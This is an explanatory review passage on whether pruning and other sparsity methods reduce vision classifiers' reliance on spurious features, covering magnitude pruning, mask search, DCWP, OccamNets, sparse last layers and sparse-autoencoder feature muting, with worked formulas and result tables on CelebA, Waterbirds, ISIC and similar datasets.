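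Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found less harm when they trained longer and removed the smallest weights in the whole network instead of the same share from each layer. Their ResNet-18, which predicted all 40 CelebA attributes at once, was slightly more accurate with 95% of its weights removed (91.3%) than when dense (90.4%).

They measured bias amplification, which for an attribute more common among women is

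$$\frac{\text{women the network labels with it}}{\text{everyone the network labels with it}} - \frac{\text{women who have it}}{\text{everyone who has it}}.$$

If 94% of blond people are women, but women make up 96% of the people the network labels blond, the amplification is 0.02. In the experiment, amplification rose only slightly until about 95% sparsity, then more steeply.

Part of the problem was that sparser networks predicted the rarer value of each attribute too infrequently. On average, the dense network predicted it 90% as often as it should have, and the network with 99.5% of its weights removed predicted it only 81% as often as it should have. Iofinova and colleagues almost eliminated the amplification at up to 90% sparsity by resetting the decision threshold for each attribute, without using gender. A similar drop in predictions of the rarer value might explain why Hooker and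 colleagues' pruned network missed more blond people of both sexes, although it can't explain the small rise in false positives.

Iofinova and colleagues also planted a spurious feature, much as in the smile detector. They added a small yellow square to 95% of the smiling faces and 5% of the unsmiling ones, then tested on faces where the square was unrelated to smiling. In another version, they removed the colour from the photographs. Pruning didn't filter out the planted feature. Bias amplification rose substantially in both dense and pruned networks, and pruning made it slightly worse for some attributes.

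However, low bias amplification doesn't guarantee good worst-group accuracy. If a network classified all the women correctly but missed 100 blond men and wrongly labelled 100 other men as blond, it would have no bias amplification.

### Searching for a better sub-network

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights after ordinary training. In the earlier two-feature example, the core weight was 0.68 and the spurious weight was 0.80 after 50 steps, so removing the smaller weight would leave a classifier that used only the spurious feature. After 230 steps, the core weight was 1.8 and the spurious weight was 0.6, so the same rule would remove the spurious feature instead. Which feature remains depends on when pruning happens, because a weight's size reflects how useful it has been for lowering the training loss so far.

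In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) froze a trained network and learned a mask, a list of which weights to keep. They gave each weight a probability of being kept and adjusted these probabilities to lower the loss, with a penalty for keeping more weights.

Researchers trained a network on handwritten digits whose colours mostly matched their class, and it came to rely on colour. It still contained a sub-network that recognised digits in random colours. To find that sub-network, they had to run the search on randomly coloured digits, which provided information that ordinary training didn't have.

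Their practical method, Modular Risk Minimization, doesn't use such images:

1. Train the full network.
2. Search for a mask using the training data.
3. Return the remaining weights to their starting values and retrain them.

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues motivate this with a linear example that has one core feature that is always right and many spurious features that are each often right. A classifier can do well in training by spreading its weight over the spurious features. If it can use only two features, it does better by including the core one.

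By the same argument, sparsity can increase reliance on a spurious feature if the spurious information is concentrated in that one feature and the core information is spread out. Suppose hair colour gives the right answer 95% of the time, and 11 small details of the face are each right 80% of the time, independently. A majority vote of the 11 details would be right 98.8% of the time, but a classifier allowed only one feature would choose hair colour. Whether sparsity helps therefore depends on which kind of feature needs fewer weights.

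Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain why a search on biased data may keep the spurious weights. In their linear model, the core feature is always right and each spurious feature is right with probability $p$. Let $\pi_c$ be the probability of keeping the core weight, $\pi_i$ the probability of keeping spurious weight $i$, and $\alpha_i$ the size of that weight relative to the core one. Their upper bound on the training error gets smaller as the following sum grows:

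$$\pi_c + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i\,\pi_i.$$

With ten spurious features, $p = 0.95$ and every $\alpha_i = 0.3$, the spurious weights can contribute at most 2.7 to this sum, and the core weight at most 1. If the groups are balanced, $p$ is 0.5 and the spurious weights contribute nothing. The router's score for hair in the earlier calculation depended on the same kind of factor. This argument relies on an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that every search will keep the spurious weights.

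Their own method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), tries to find the minority images without group labels:

1. As in Just Train Twice, treat the images that a first network misclassifies as likely minority images. Here, the first network's loss emphasises easy images.
2. Train the main network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
3. Search for a mask, giving extra weight to the likely minority images. A second loss encourages the network to represent them similarly to other images of the same class.
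4. Remove the other weights and continue training the ones that remain, using the same two losses.

The table gives accuracy in percent on balanced test sets. Plain mask search is Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues' practical method.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Plain mask search | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.5% minority images | 62.4 | 61.0 | 93.4 |
| Coloured digits, 5% | 95.2 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
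| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 22.0 | 23.9 | 35.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 45.7 | 47.0 | 56.2 |

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues had reported improvements in their own experiments, but here plain mask search did about as well as ordinary training. DCWP did much better, especially when minority images were rare.

Some of that gain came from reweighting the images, not from removing weights. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 47.0% for ordinary training, 67.9% with DCWP's losses but no pruning, and 79.3% with pruning as well. Pruning added 11.4 points to worst-group accuracy, while average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.5%. This is good evidence that removing well-chosen weights can help a minority group. Park, Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling a new mask at every training step makes it harder for the network to memorise the few minority images.

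The method also improved accuracy when step 1 made many mistakes. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority images, 86% of the images it flagged were from minority groups, and the final accuracy was 41.6%. With a cruder way of flagging, only 20% of the flagged images were from minority groups, but accuracy was still 36.2%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary training.

These results are compatible with the harm from magnitude pruning because Hooker and colleagues kept the weights that ordinary training had made large, while DCWP kept weights that worked on both majority and likely minority images.

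### Fewer layers and image locations

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, redesigned ResNet-18 to use as few layers and image locations as possible. The network can give its answer after any of three blocks of layers. At each of these exits, a gate estimates the probability that the current answer is right, and the network stops if the estimate is at least 0.5. In training, an image's weight in the loss at the next exit is

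$$1 - g + 0.1,$$

where $g$ is the gate's estimate at the previous exit. An image with an estimate of 0.9 has a weight of 0.2, and one with an estimate of 0.2 has a weight of 0.9, so later layers concentrate on images that earlier ones found hard.

Each exit also computes class scores for every location in a grid over the image. Where the score for the correct class is below its average across the image, a penalty pushes all the class scores towards the same value, so those locations have little effect on the answer.

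Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan compared this design with an ordinary ResNet-18. They also tested each combined with Predictive Group Invariance (PGI), a correction method that uses group labels or guesses at them. COCO-on-Places images show objects pasted onto scenes. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with PGI | OccamNet | OccamNet with PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
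| Biased MNIST | 36.8 | 48.6 | 65.0 | 69.6 |
| COCO-on-Places | 35.6 | 42.7 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| BAR, pictures of actions | 51.3 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 55.9 |

The OccamNet did far better than the ordinary ResNet on Biased MNIST and clearly better on COCO-on-Places. On BAR, its gain of 1.3 points was smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9. The OccamNet had about 8 million parameters and the ResNet about 12 million, so extra capacity can't explain the gains.

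Training an OccamNet doesn't require group labels. But the researchers tuned its settings on unbiased validation images for Biased MNIST and COCO-on-Places, which gave them information about conditions where the correlation didn't hold.

The exits and the location penalty worked best together. With only one exit, accuracy on Biased MNIST was 35.9%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet's. With several exits but no location penalty, it was 48.2%.

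The benefit also depended on where the spurious feature was. In Biased MNIST, letters that accompany a particular digit appear elsewhere in the image. The ordinary ResNet was 11 points less accurate when these letters were misleading, but the OccamNet had no such gap. When the digit's colour was misleading, the gap was 46 points for the ResNet and 35 points for the OccamNet. The location penalty can't remove the colour without removing the digit, and colour is probably simple enough for an early exit to use. Even so, the OccamNet's accuracy on digits with a misleading colour was 61.5%, compared with 32.1% for the ResNet.

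Hair colour in the smile detector would be a difficult case too. The locations showing hair would favour the correct class in 95% of the training images, so the penalty might keep them and suppress the mouth. An early exit could then classify the image by hair colour. For a smiling blond person, the gate would have to detect that this prediction was wrong, possibly before the image had passed through enough layers for the network to identify the smile. The loss weights would partly counteract this by giving minority images more weight at later exits.

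Pruning and OccamNets both make a network simpler, so Shrestha and colleagues discuss the apparent conflict between their results and those of Hooker and colleagues. They point out that the pruning study didn't vary depth. Pruning gives every image the same smaller network, while an OccamNet can still use all its layers for hard images.

### A sparse last layer

A classifier's last layer normally gives some weight to every feature it receives. In a ResNet-50, that means 2,048 weights per class, too many for a person to check. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) replaces this layer with a sparse linear model, fitted with an elastic net, which penalises the absolute and squared values of the weights. The absolute penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. A person can then inspect the few features left for each class, for example by viewing the images that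 activate each one most strongly.

The paper includes experiments in which people tried to predict the model's behaviour, detect spurious correlations and explain misclassifications. It presents the sparse layer as a way to make networks easier to debug, which is a different goal from making them ignore spurious features automatically.

The penalty might favour the wrong feature. In the two-feature example, hair was the larger, spurious feature and needed only a third of the mouth's weight to give the majority images the same margin, so its absolute penalty would also be a third as large. Rescaling both features to the same size would remove this advantage, but hair might still be easier for the backbone to extract. Someone who noticed that "smiling" depended on hair could then delete that feature, using their own judgement instead of group labels to decide that it was spurious.

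This works only if a feature has a clear meaning. A feature that responded to both blond hair and smiling mouths would be hard to interpret, and deleting it would also remove information about the mouth.

### Muting sparse internal features

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, try to separate such mixed features before removing any of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a list of numbers into a longer list, most of which should be close to zero, and then reconstructs the original. Its loss for one image is

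$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |h_j|,$$

where $x$ is the classifier's list of features, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ in the longer list, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The researchers hope that each unit will then represent one thing, such as water or a type of beak.

The correction has three steps:

1. Label a few images according to whether the spurious feature is present, and calculate how strongly each unit's activity correlates with it.
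2. Set the most strongly correlated 1% of units to zero for every image.
3. Reconstruct the features and pass them to the original last layer, which stays unchanged.

The method might mute the core feature if its labelled images had the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set. In that set, a unit that detected waterbirds perfectly and ignored the background would still have a correlation of about 0.87 with water backgrounds. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers of images from each group. They can also use images from only one class, such as 25 waterbirds on land and 25 on water, so that differences between bird types can't affect the correlation.

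The table compares the worst-group accuracy (%) of this method and last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and on skin-lesion photographs from ISIC. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign ISIC images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones.

| Network and dataset | No correction | Retraining, 100 labelled images | Muting, 50 | Retraining, 800 | Muting, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
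| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 58.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 | 50.3 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

For ResNet-50 on ISIC, muting more than doubled worst-group accuracy with only 50 labelled images, while retraining with 100 lowered it. With 800 images, the two methods performed about equally well. On Waterbirds, muting's 3.4-point lead over retraining with few labels is less certain because each test group had only 100 images.

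Results were weaker for AlexNet, an older network with fewer layers. On Waterbirds, muting scored below last-layer retraining with both few and many labels. On ISIC, it scored higher than retraining with few labels but lower with many. The autoencoder may have separated AlexNet's core and spurious features less well.

Accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first few units, then stayed roughly level until they had muted more than 70%. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to the number of muted units. It could also mean that many of the units hardly affected the answer. Muting the same number of randomly chosen units would show how much the correlations contributed, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

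### Does sparsity help without guidance?

Plain mask search is the most direct test of sparsity alone, because it removes weights without any indication of which images belong to minority groups. In the nine settings that Park, Lee and colleagues tested, its scores ranged from 1.4 points below ordinary training to 2.5 points above it. DCWP beat ordinary training in all nine, by 2.8 to 31 points, although part of that gain came from reweighting.

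OccamNets are the best counterexample, since nothing in their training identifies the spurious feature. But their preference for few locations assumes that the spurious feature lies away from the object. That assumption was right for the letters in Biased MNIST and wrong for the digit's colour, and the remaining gap was smaller for the letters. Sparsity therefore helps when minority images, labels, a person's judgement or a suitable assumption about the data determines what the network drops, but it isn't reliable on its own.
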